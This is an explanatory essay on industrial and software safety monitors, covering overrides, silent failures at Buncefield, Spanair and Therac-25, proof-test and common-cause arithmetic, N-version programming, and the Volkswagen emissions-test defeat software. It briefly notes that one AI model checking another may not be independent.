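An override that expires halfway through a repair can cause trouble by restoring the trip before the work is done. A warning half an hour beforehand gives staff time to finish or ask for an extension. The extension should need the same approval as the original override, or people will renew it out of habit. For a compressor's start-up override, a timer can restore the oil-pressure trip after a fixed number of seconds, so nobody has to remember to do it.

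If independent approval takes too long, staff may resort to makeshift methods. A site that runs at night needs someone available then to approve overrides. When a crew has only seconds to act, the default should be to stop the machine and ask afterwards, as the railway's rules required. The override control should also be out of reach while the machine is running, unless leaving the protection on could be more dangerous than suspending it. In that case, the control can stay within reach but automatically report every use to someone outside the crew.

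The substitute safeguard has to act within the process safety time. If none is fast enough, the plant should stop until the trip works again. An operator who stands in for the trip needs to know exactly at which reading to press the stop button, and must be free to press it without asking permission. The bridge crew on Deepwater Horizon had plenty of information on their panel but had no such instruction.

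The evidence for these rules comes mainly from accidents in which one or more of them were missing. We can't tell from it how often sites that follow all six still have accidents, or which rule contributes most. A site can use the log to check whether people are following the other rules. The log also records which trips people override repeatedly, and managers should treat these as faults to repair. On Tangmere, a log would have recorded crews repeatedly cancelling the brakes after responding late to the horn, which was a reason to find a warning that drivers could notice.

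## Finding out whether the monitor still works

A log can show that somebody has switched a tripwire off, but it can't show a silent failure, such as a lever dropping out of place or a relay's contacts sticking together, because nobody records a failure they haven't noticed.

A cut wire in a fail-safe circuit stops the machine, so somebody usually repairs it the same day. A silent failure can last for years, and a long record without accidents doesn't rule it out. Suppose a device fails silently once every 50 years on average. After ten years without a test or an event that should trigger it, there is an 18% chance that it has failed.

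### The overflow at Buncefield

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, had two protections against overfilling. A gauge showed the petrol level on a control-room screen and set off three alarms at successive heights. An independent high-level switch, set above those three heights, was meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

The fullest account of why both failed is the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, which Britain's regulators for major accident hazards published in 2011. An earlier official report had left out many of the causes because criminal proceedings were still under way. The night of 10 to 11 December 2005 went as follows:

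1. At 18:50 a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol into the tank.
2. At 03:05 the gauge stuck. The level on the screen stopped rising, so none of the three alarms could sound.
3. By 05:37 the tank was full and petrol was spilling from vents in its roof. The independent switch had not responded.
4. In the still air, a cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across.
5. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which also started a water pump. The cloud exploded almost at once, probably because of a spark from the pump.

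More than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the industrial estate next door was quiet early on a Sunday.

The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the cause. The supervisors didn't record the faults in the defects log, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge failed.

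On the night itself, about 1.4 million litres entered Tank 912 between 03:05 and 05:37, based on the flow rate of 550 cubic metres an hour before a late increase. That is nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, yet the level on the screen did not move. This mismatch was a sign of trouble, but the supervisors had no direct reading of the flow from that pipeline, and the tank's window was at or near the back of a stack on the only screen. Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed.

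### The padlock on the test lever

The independent switch gave no such signs. Its moving part was a weight hanging inside the tank. When the tank's floating deck rose far enough to lift the weight, a magnet rose with it and operated the switch. A lever on the outside allowed technicians to test the switch without filling the tank, and it had three positions:

| Position of the lever | Effect on Tank 912 |
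|---|---|
| Raised | Lifted the magnet and set off the alarm, as a test |
| Horizontal | Left the switch ready to respond to the floating deck |
| Lowered | Disabled the switch |

The lever had a lowered position because the same model of switch could also detect a low level, and technicians tested it for that use by pushing the lever down. The lowered position had no use on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal between tests, because the lever could otherwise drop under gravity.

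The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not make this clear to its customers. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and installed the switch without it. Nobody at the depot knew that the padlock mattered. After the periodic tests, the lever stayed in the disabled position or was free to fall into it.

These tests would have been misleading even if technicians had done them on time. Raising the lever set off the alarm whatever position it started in. A technician could therefore have found the lever hanging down, raised it, heard the alarm and recorded a pass, even though the switch had been useless since the last test.

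A proper test would have started by recording the lever's position before anyone touched it, and ended with a second person checking that the lever was horizontal and the padlock was in place. The most informative test would have been to lift the weight, as the floating deck does, with the lever where the technician intended to leave it, because the alarm would not have sounded if the lever was down.

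The control-room screen also had a red "stop" button that was supposed to close the valves at the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this. Motherwell never tested the button, though pressing it once would have revealed the fault.

After the accident, TAV added a pin that keeps the lever from dropping below the horizontal. This is better than telling technicians to remember the padlock, because the lever can no longer reach the dangerous position.

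### How often to test

The longer the time between tests, the longer a silent failure can remain undetected. For a single device, engineers can work out the effect in three steps, again assuming 0.02 silent failures a year and a test every year:

1. The chance that the device fails in a given year is about 2%.
2. The failure is as likely to occur early in the year as late, so it goes undetected for six months on average.
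3. Multiplying the two gives 0.02 × ½ = 0.01. The device is out of action for 1% of the time, so a demand that arrives at random has a 1% chance of finding it out of action.

For any failure rate and test interval:

average probability of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* expresses the underlying idea as failure rate multiplied by mean downtime, which here is half the test interval. The table also gives the result for a hazard that places a demand on the device once every ten years.

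| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Probability just before the next test | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.08% | 0.17% | 12,000 years |
| One year | 1% | 2% | 1,000 years |
| Five years | 5% | 10% | 200 years |

The formula is an approximation for short intervals. At five years the exact average is 4.8%, and for a device that nobody tests in 20 years the formula gives 20% instead of 17.6%. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts it to devices that face no more than one demand a year and no more than two for each proof test. It also assumes that repairs take little time compared with the test interval. Buncefield didn't meet that condition either. By the first week of April 2004, staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not replace the switch until 1 July,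 a delay that alone made it unavailable for nearly a quarter of the year.

### When the formula is too optimistic

The calculation assumes that every test is perfect. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide this into three assumptions: the test reveals every silent failure, it introduces no new ones, and it takes place under the same conditions as a real demand. They call these assumptions unrealistic, but sometimes close enough to reality.

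An incomplete test leaves some faults in place for as long as the device is in use. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from a maker of control systems, splits the formula in two. Faults that the test can find last for half the test interval on average, and faults it can't find last for half the device's lifetime. If a yearly test finds 80% of faults and the device stays in service for 20 years, the result is:

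(0.8 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2) + (0.2 × 0.02 × 20 ÷ 2) = 0.8% + 4% = 4.8%

Testing every month instead of every year would lower this only to about 4.1%. A better yearly test that found 95% of faults would lower it to about 2%. A site with a weak test should therefore improve the test before running it more often.

Improving the test may be difficult. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that tests reveal every fault "overly optimistic" for many applications, because deliberately upsetting a process is often impractical or dangerous. For example, an operator would not fill a petrol tank to the brim to check its high-level switch. The site can instead test the parts separately, perhaps lifting the switch's weight on one occasion and closing the valves on another, but it then has to make sure that the tests also cover every link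 between the parts.

Technicians can also leave the device disabled after a test. If they do this after one test in a hundred, and nobody notices before the next test, the probability of failure on demand rises by one percentage point, however often they test. The device listed at 0.08% in the table would then fail on about 1.08% of demands. If the procedure omits a vital step, as at Buncefield, testing more often does not help.

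The third assumption fails when the test is easier on the device than a real demand. A valve that closes smoothly with the plant shut down may jam against full pressure. The routine test of the Tangara pedal had the same weakness, because an engineer pressed the pedal deliberately.

### The take-off warning in Madrid

On 20 August 2008, Spanair flight 5022 crashed seconds after lifting off from Madrid-Barajas airport, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. The aircraft, an MD-82, had a take-off warning system meant to alert them to this mistake, but the cockpit recorder captured no warning from it during the take-off run.

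Flight crews do sometimes need the take-off warning. CIAIAC's *Report A-032/2008* (2011), by Spain's air accident investigators, cites 88 reports from 1988 to 2009 in a NASA database, all of take-off warnings caused by a wrong flap setting. In Madrid, the captain interrupted the checklist just as the first officer reached the item on flaps, and the crew then missed further chances to notice the wrong setting.

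Spanair required crews to test the warning system only before the first flight of the day. This aircraft had flown from Barcelona that morning, so the last required test had taken place more than five hours earlier. In 1987, after a similar crash in Detroit in which the warning had lost its electrical power, the manufacturer recommended a test before every flight. The manufacturer's manual was less clear, because it called for a test on "through flights" without defining the term.

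Testing the warning before engine start would have cut the time a new fault could go unnoticed to about 15 minutes. CIAIAC concluded that such a test could have found the fault, or at least made finding it more likely. It could not be more certain because it never established why the warning had failed, and an intermittent fault might have disappeared during the test.

The investigators mainly suspected a relay that signaled to several systems whether the aircraft was on the ground. About an hour before the crash, the crew had turned back from the runway because the heater on a temperature probe was running, which should happen only in flight. The same relay controlled the heater and the take-off warning. In a ground test on a similar aircraft, cutting the relay's power disabled the warning, and the only sign in the cockpit was a high probe temperature. But examination of the relay from the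 wreck suggested a fault only in the heater's contacts, and in laboratory tests such a fault did not affect the warning's contacts.

Mechanics disconnected the overheating probe's heater, which the rules allowed in that day's weather. If the relay did disable the take-off warning, they had removed the only visible sign of the fault. They had no reason to suspect that the overheating was connected to the warning. CIAIAC recommended that the instructions for this repair include a test of the take-off warning.

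A near-accident 14 months earlier shows how maintenance can disable the same warning. CIAIAC's *Report IN-022/2007* (2009) describes an MD-83 that took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted. It rolled about 60 degrees to each side before it gained enough speed to recover, and landed with all 146 people unhurt. Mechanics had opened a circuit breaker the night before to test the strobe lights, and it was still open. Several systems therefore received a signal that the aircraft was in flight, which switched off the take-off warning. The crew skipped the test that would have shown this, and tried to reset other fault indications without finding out what had caused them.

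Boeing scheduled the strobe test every 450 flying hours, but the maintenance company did it at every daily check. For an aircraft that flies ten hours a day, that means opening the breaker 45 times as often, and each time someone could forget to close it.

In October 2008, European regulators required a test of the take-off warning before every flight on this family of aircraft. The following month, the FAA, the American regulator, issued an alert that only recommended the test. The warning can still fail between the test and the take-off, so CIAIAC also asked for a change to the design rules. It wanted them to ensure either that no single fault could disable the warning or that the crew would get a clear signal when it failed. The existing rules were inconsistent. They did not allow the aircraft to leave with a broken take-off warning, but they classed the warning as non-essential and so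 did not require any indication that it was broken.

### Fault masking

Even a device that reports its own faults can lose the report. This can happen on machines with several guarded doors, where designers often save wiring by connecting the interlocks in series. Each door has two contacts, one in each of two parallel circuits, and a monitoring relay lets the machine run only when both circuits are closed. If one circuit opens and the other doesn't, the relay registers a fault and blocks a restart. Fault masking defeats this check as follows:

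1. A contact on door 1 welds itself shut, so one circuit can no longer open there.
2. Somebody opens door 1. The other circuit opens and stops the machine. The relay detects the mismatch and refuses to restart.
3. While looking for the problem, the operator opens door 2, which is healthy. Both circuits open, as they should.
4. The relay now registers a normal stop and clears the fault. The operator closes both doors, and the machine starts.
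5. Weeks later, the remaining contact on door 1 fails too. Somebody opens the door, and the machine keeps running.

The operator has done nothing wrong and may think opening and closing the doors fixed the problem. If door 2 is already open when somebody opens door 1, the mismatch doesn't appear at all. A technician should therefore test each door separately with all the others shut, and check both circuits each time. Designers can prevent the masking by giving each door its own input to the controller, or by using switches that monitor themselves and hold a fault until somebody repairs it.

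### A watchdog that keeps being reset

The regular signal that resets a watchdog timer is also a proxy, because it shows only that the code sending it is still running.

Suppose a controller has one task that reads the level in a tank and another, driven by a hardware clock, that updates the time on the display. A programmer puts the watchdog reset in the clock task because that task runs reliably every tenth of a second. Then the level task gets stuck waiting for a sensor that never responds. The clock task still resets the watchdog, the display shows the last level it received, and the tank keeps filling. An operator would see a plausible number that never changes, much as the supervisors at Buncefield did.

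A safer program makes each important task set a marker when it completes a cycle. A separate routine resets the watchdog only if all the markers are present, then erases them. The watchdog therefore acts if any of these tasks stops. It still won't detect a task that runs on time but produces wrong results, so the program also needs to check whether the readings make sense.

Testers can find a misplaced reset by stopping each task in turn and checking that the watchdog acts. Freezing the whole computer is a poor substitute because it also stops the misplaced reset, so the watchdog passes the test.

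### Proof tests, self-diagnosis and live drills

Engineers look for silent failures in three main ways. One is a live drill, in which staff create a realistic demand under controlled conditions and see whether the people and equipment together carry out the stop.

| Method | What it finds best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof test | Faults in parts that move only on a demand, such as valves and relays | Faults outside the tested parts, faults that begin later or come and go, and mistakes made in finishing the test |
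| Continuous self-diagnosis | Broken wires, lost signals and readings that contradict each other | A valve that has rusted open, a wrong but plausible reading, and faults in the diagnosis itself |
| Live drill | Missing connections, unclear duties and stops that take too long | Conditions too dangerous to create, faults that begin later, and mistakes people make only when taken by surprise |

Self-diagnosis has the largest effect on the formula's result because it shortens downtime from months to minutes. If it catches 90% of silent failures at once and a yearly proof test catches the rest, the probability of failure on demand in the example falls from 1% to about 0.1%. That gain depends on somebody acting on the faults it reports. The gauge at Buncefield and the fault lights at Lanzarote both showed signs of trouble, but people cleared the symptom and carried on.

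A live drill is slower and more disruptive, so a site can hold only a few, and a few successes are weak evidence of high reliability. But a drill can find faults that nobody thought to put in a test procedure. At Buncefield, a manager could have asked the night shift to stop a delivery from the pipeline that fed Tank 912 while the tank still had plenty of room. The supervisors would have found that the red button did nothing and that they had to telephone another terminal. They could also have timed how long the flow took to stop.

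Whichever methods a site uses, technicians should record the state of each device before they clean, adjust or repair it. Without that record, the site cannot tell whether its assumed failure rate is right. A site with 50 identical switches and an assumed rate of 0.02 failures per switch per year should find about one failed switch in each yearly test. If that rate is right, the chance of finding five or more is about 0.4%. A site that finds five therefore probably has a true rate closer to 0.1, which would make the probability of failure on demand about 5% instead of 1%.

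## Keeping the monitor independent of what it monitors

Even a frequently tested device can fail between tests, so designers often fit a second one. They also try to keep a tripwire separate from the machine's ordinary controls, so that a fault that makes the machine dangerous doesn't also disable the tripwire. Both precautions depend on independence, meaning that the failure of one part doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards at once.

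Two components can look independent on a wiring diagram and still rely on the same things. A designer can check for shared dependencies by listing everything each component needs to work and looking for items that appear on both lists.

| What the two parts share | How one fault disables both | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A stuck reading misleads everything that uses it | Three alarms at Buncefield relied on one gauge |
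| Power or final action | Neither part can carry out the stop | AWS and TPWS on Tangmere used the same brake valve |
| Code | A programming error affects both the control and the check | The Therac-25, described below |
| Data | Both parts act on the same wrong value | At Lanzarote, one open breaker made several systems respond as if the aircraft were in flight |
| Staff | One person makes the same mistake twice | A technician calibrates two sensors with one faulty instrument |
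| Supplier | One firm's misunderstanding reaches both parts | One contractor serviced the gauge at Buncefield and installed the switch |
| Assumptions | Each part relies on the other to cover a gap | Medical rules for Tangara drivers took the pedal for granted |

Two safeguards on one machine always share something, even if it is only the building. The designer has to judge which shared items are likely to fail and separate those first.

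### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), is based on lawsuits and regulators' files. It lacks detailed information on how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), developed the software.

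The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it aimed a much stronger beam at a target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, and another position held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it reached the patient in concentrated form.

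AECL and a French partner made the Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer to older machines for convenience. Both models kept the hardware interlocks, and the Therac-20 also had separate circuits that monitored the beam. AECL designed the later Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. One program set up the machine, turned on the beam and checked that it was safe to do so.

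AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, a figure apparently based only on hardware faults.

In March 1986 and again in April, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. Each time, one routine had already read the first entry and set the beam for X-rays, while another read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. Apparently nothing in the program compared the beam setting with the turntable position. Both patients died. The first had been prescribed 180 rads, and Leveson and Turner cite simulations that suggest he received between 16,500 and 25,000.

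The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 came from an error in the safety check itself. Leveson and Turner describe a one-byte variable that determined whether the program checked the turntable's position:

1. Any value except zero meant that the program had to check the position. At zero, it skipped the check.
2. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, a set-up routine ran several hundred times and added one to the variable on each pass.
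3. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero.
4. The operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment. The program skipped the check and did not register that the mirror was still in the beam's path.
5. The beam came on at full energy, with no target in place and nothing to spread it.

The routine that prepared the treatment therefore also controlled whether the check ran. AECL corrected the error by setting the variable to a fixed value instead of adding one to it. Testing would probably have missed the error, because an operator who repeated the same steps 20 times with random timing had about a 92% chance of never seeing it.

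The remaining safeguards failed too. During the first Tyler overdose, the display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. The hazard itself had disabled the sensor, because the beam was too concentrated for the chambers that measured the dose and made them read low. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She was used to the machine pausing for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

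### Why the Therac-20 harmed nobody

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, investigated whether the same thing could happen on the centre's Therac-20, on which students trained. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week, then stopped for months. Borger found that new students corrected their entries in unusual ways, and that certain sequences triggered the same programming error as at Tyler. On the Therac-20, the separate circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the only result was a blown fuse.

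The hardware had protected patients so well that nobody had noticed the software was dangerous. AECL's 1983 analysis assumed that testing on a simulator and use on treatment machines had reduced programming errors, but a program's good record may be due to the interlocks around it. Before removing an old safeguard, designers should find out how often it acts and why. In Chicago, logging each blown fuse and what the student had just typed might have exposed the error years earlier.

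Leveson and Turner could not link the first three overdoses to particular software errors, so nobody can show that the Therac-20's circuits would have prevented all six. But a circuit that monitors the beam doesn't need to identify the error that made the beam dangerous.

In September 1985, a consultant to the clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, where the second overdose had happened, recommended an independent sensor on the turntable. AECL instead blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch arrangement and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at the hospital in Yakima developed burns that December, the hospital did not suspect an overdose, and it later cited AECL's claim as one reason. Four overdoses occurred between the consultant's recommendation and February 1987, when AECL announced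 that it would fit the sensor.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. Leveson and Turner report that the FDA asked for a detailed description of the part of this safeguard that relied on software. The request was sensible because a new safeguard can easily depend on the component it is supposed to check. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to their article, describes two other functions whose code was too complex for inspectors to be confident in it. AECL fitted both functions with interlocks that worked without the computer.

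### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose a plant has two identical trips, either of which can stop the process, and each fails on 1% of demands. That is the figure from the previous section for a device that fails silently once in 50 years and has a yearly test. The usual model divides each device's failures into those with a cause of their own and those with a cause that disables both devices:

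1. If all failures were independent, both devices would fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands, or once in 10,000.
2. Now suppose that one failure in ten has a shared cause. Both devices then fail from that cause on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands.
3. Each device fails from causes of its own on 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of demands. Both do so by coincidence on 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of demands.
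4. Adding the two results gives 0.001081, or about once in 900 demands.

Engineers call the shared fraction beta (β). If p is each device's probability of failure on demand:

probability that both fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

Shared causes produce 93% of the pair's failures in this example. The table shows why adding more identical devices helps so little.

| Shared fraction | Two devices fail together | Three devices fail together |
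|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 10,000 demands | Once in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | Once in 5,000 | Once in 9,900 |
| 5% | Once in 1,700 | Once in 2,000 |
| 10% | Once in 925 | Once in 1,000 |
| 20% | Once in 480 | Once in 500 |

When the shared fraction is 10%, adding a third device improves the result by only 8%, while halving the shared fraction improves it by more than 80%.

A site that tests each device once a year can reduce the effect of shared causes at almost no cost by testing the two devices six months apart instead of on the same day. A shared failure then goes unnoticed for an average of three months instead of six, provided that a technician who finds that one device has failed checks the other immediately. This nearly halves the pair's probability of failure. Staggering the tests also makes it less likely that one technician will make the same mistake on both devices.

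The shared fraction is the least certain number in the calculation. Few plants see enough double failures to measure it, so engineers usually estimate it. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related control systems, provides a checklist on design, installation and operation, and engineers convert the total score into a fraction. According to the training site Instrumentation Tools, many plants assume between 1% and 5%, which is reasonable only with good engineering practice. Researchers who reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas facilities in Norway found higher fractions than many data sources give. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however, has warned that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failures. A designer should therefore repeat the calculation with a higher fraction, perhaps twice the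 estimate, and check whether the pair is still good enough.

The model works well for random failures, such as those caused by corrosion or a bad batch of relays, but poorly for design errors. Two computers that run the same program contain the same programming errors, so the shared fraction for those errors is 100%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

One apparent solution is N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program for the same task and the programs vote. This relies on the teams making different mistakes, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

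Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

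Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

In one pair, the link was so strong that a program from Irvine failed all 323 times a program from Virginia did. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in the million cases, so by chance the two would be expected to fail together less than once.

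Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one overlooked the case where three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. They also offered an untested hypothesis that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to the same faults. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

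Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students criticised the experiment in several papers. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered them point by point:

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| The students worked casually and did not follow a proper N-version process | The programs failed in 0.07% of cases on average, compared with 27% in a UCLA experiment that may have used harder cases |
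| Two hundred tests were too few | The students had already tested their programs, and another study found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind joint failures |
| The task was too small to allow much variety | All the experiments used small programs, and UCLA's longer specifications dictated more of the design |
| UCLA's experiments found few identical faults | Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and UCLA had not tested for independence |
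| Programs outvote the truth only if they give the same wrong answer | A system that gives no answer when it should has also failed |

The last criticism is stronger than the reply suggests, because a tripwire can treat disagreement as a reason to stop. Swedish State Railways did this in the Gothenburg area, where signals turned red if two control programs disagreed. But the final output of a tripwire is usually just "trip" or "don't trip", so two programs that both miss a hazard give the same wrong answer, even if they went wrong for different reasons.

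The best evidence against the critics is a later experiment by David Eckhardt of NASA and colleagues, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, it also found that failures were not independent, and one of the critics was on the team. Neither experiment used professional programmers or large systems, and Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other applications.

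Their experiment also showed that voting helps. Groups of three programs failed about 40 times per million cases on average, compared with 700 for a single program, but they would have failed only about once per million if the programs had failed independently. In the terms of the common-cause model, when one program failed, another picked at random failed with it about 1.8% of the time. This rate varied enormously between pairs. Some pairs never failed together, while in one pair, one program's failures always coincided with the other's. A designer who commissions two versions can't know in advance how often they will fail together.

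They may not be able to find out afterwards either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. For the most critical aircraft systems, American regulators in practice accept no more than one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one system.

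### What diversity and separation cost

An identical second device is the cheapest to buy, install and maintain, and it protects well against random wear. A device that works differently costs more but shares fewer causes of failure, so it can be worth having even if it is less reliable. Suppose the second device fails on 2% of demands instead of 1%, but only 2% of the first device's failures also disable the second. Both devices then fail together about once in 2,500 demands, compared with once in 925 for the identical pair. The advantage depends on that low percentage of shared failures, which the designer must justify by checking the list of shared items.

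Different devices also need different spare parts, manuals and test procedures, so technicians have more to learn and more chances to leave something disconnected. Any second device that can stop the process on its own also adds false trips, which give people a reason to defeat it. A common compromise is to fit three devices and stop the process when any two agree. With the same 1% failure probability and 10% shared fraction, such a group fails about once in 800 demands, slightly more often than the pair, but a single faulty sensor can no longer stop the plant. The three devices share a voting unit, which must also be added to the list.

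Physical separation means running the cables along different routes, using different power supplies and connecting the sensors to the process at different points. It protects against a fire, a flood or a digger that cuts through a cable. It is much cheaper to do in a new plant than in an old one, where it may require a shutdown and new openings in walls. Separation should include the computer network, because a monitor that attackers can reach is a target. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against a plant's safety controllers. A separate network makes remote diagnosis and software updates less convenient, so staff may be tempted to connect the two networks temporarily. That connection should follow the same rules as any other override.

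Distance does nothing about shared ideas. The programmers in Virginia and California worked about 3,000 miles apart and still made the same mistakes.

Writing N separate versions of a program costs around N times as much as writing one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun to experiment with many versions of one specification, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Lower costs don't make the versions independent, because programs written by one model may repeat the same misunderstandings of the specification. Similarly, an AI model may not be independent of another model it checks.

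When the budget is small, a simple device that only measures the hazard directly is often the better choice. The circuit AECL added to stop the beam after one dangerous pulse worked without information about the prescription, the mode or what the operator had typed. Such a device is easier to test thoroughly than a second copy of the control program. Knight and Leveson similarly expected that most projects could afford to duplicate only their most critical functions. The designer still has to make sure that nobody later puts the device under the main computer's control. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), a retrospective 30 years after the accidents, found that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

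Leveson also writes that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. If she is right, two teams working from the same flawed requirement will build devices that miss the same hazard, however different their code and wiring. The specification is also the easiest part to duplicate. A second person can describe the hazard and choose a signal before seeing the first team's choice. In Kletz's firefighting water example, the first team measured pressure. Someone told only to make sure that water would come out of the hose might have opened a valve and measured the flow.

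## Monitoring a party that gains by passing the test

A relay sticks at the same rate whether or not anybody plans to test it, so technicians can estimate that rate from past tests and rely on it next year. But a company that must pass a test before it can sell a product can find out what the test measures and improve only that. It can pass without taping down a switch or wedging a pedal, because the instrument accurately measures behaviour that occurs only during the test.

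A test's past accuracy is a poor guide to its future accuracy once the party being tested gains by passing. Suppose a laboratory test ranked a thousand engines in the same order as measurements on the road, but the engines were built when nothing depended on the ranking. Once the test decides which engines go on sale, makers look for changes that improve the laboratory result, and the cheapest of these may do nothing on the road. Kletz's water alarm could also read safe during an emergency, but only after a mistake had put the pipe into the wrong state, whereas an engine maker profits from finding a similar flaw in the test.

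### What the Volkswagen test measured

American rules limited new diesel cars to 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides (NOx, a group of harmful gases) per kilometre. To certify a model, its maker ran a car on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. The sequence included a cold start, a stretch with a warm engine and a restart after a ten-minute stop. It had no hills or bends.

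The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on real roads. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these averages, in grams of NOx per kilometre:

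| Where the car ran | Volkswagen with a NOx trap | Volkswagen with urea injection | BMW with urea injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory certification test | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hill road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |

Both Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

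A faulty instrument could not explain the gap. When the researchers tested a Volkswagen on the rollers, the portable equipment's NOx total came within about 10% of the laboratory's. The cars showed no fault codes, and the road trips began with warm engines, when the exhaust treatment should work best. Thompson and colleagues still did not allege cheating. They suggested that one Volkswagen might have too small a catalyst or a setting that saved urea, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars.

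The true explanation was software that detected an emissions test and turned the cars' full emission controls on only while it lasted, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software relied on inputs such as steering wheel position, how long the engine had been running and air pressure, which together matched the official test procedure. About 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had this kind of software, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

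A stricter laboratory test would not have helped much. The researchers also had results for a faster, more aggressive driving sequence on the rollers, in which the Volkswagen with urea injection emitted about 97% less than the limit. Regulators could have cut the limit for the ordinary test by 60% and that car would still have passed.

### The regulators' follow-up

After the study, the EPA and the California Air Resources Board asked Volkswagen to explain the results. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's engineers tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much on the road. The regulators then said they would not certify the 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did.

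Withholding approval worked because it put the burden on the company to explain the gap between the car's laboratory and road results. Regulators could refuse approval until the gap was explained, without having to find the relevant lines among millions of lines of code.

Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia researchers, says that serendipity played a major role in the discovery and puts the award for the study at about $69,000. Regulators had already met the problem in lorries. Kappanna (2015), in *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*, traces the in-use emissions standards for lorry engines to an earlier legal settlement with the engines' manufacturers. Official checks on cars, however, were still done only in the laboratory.

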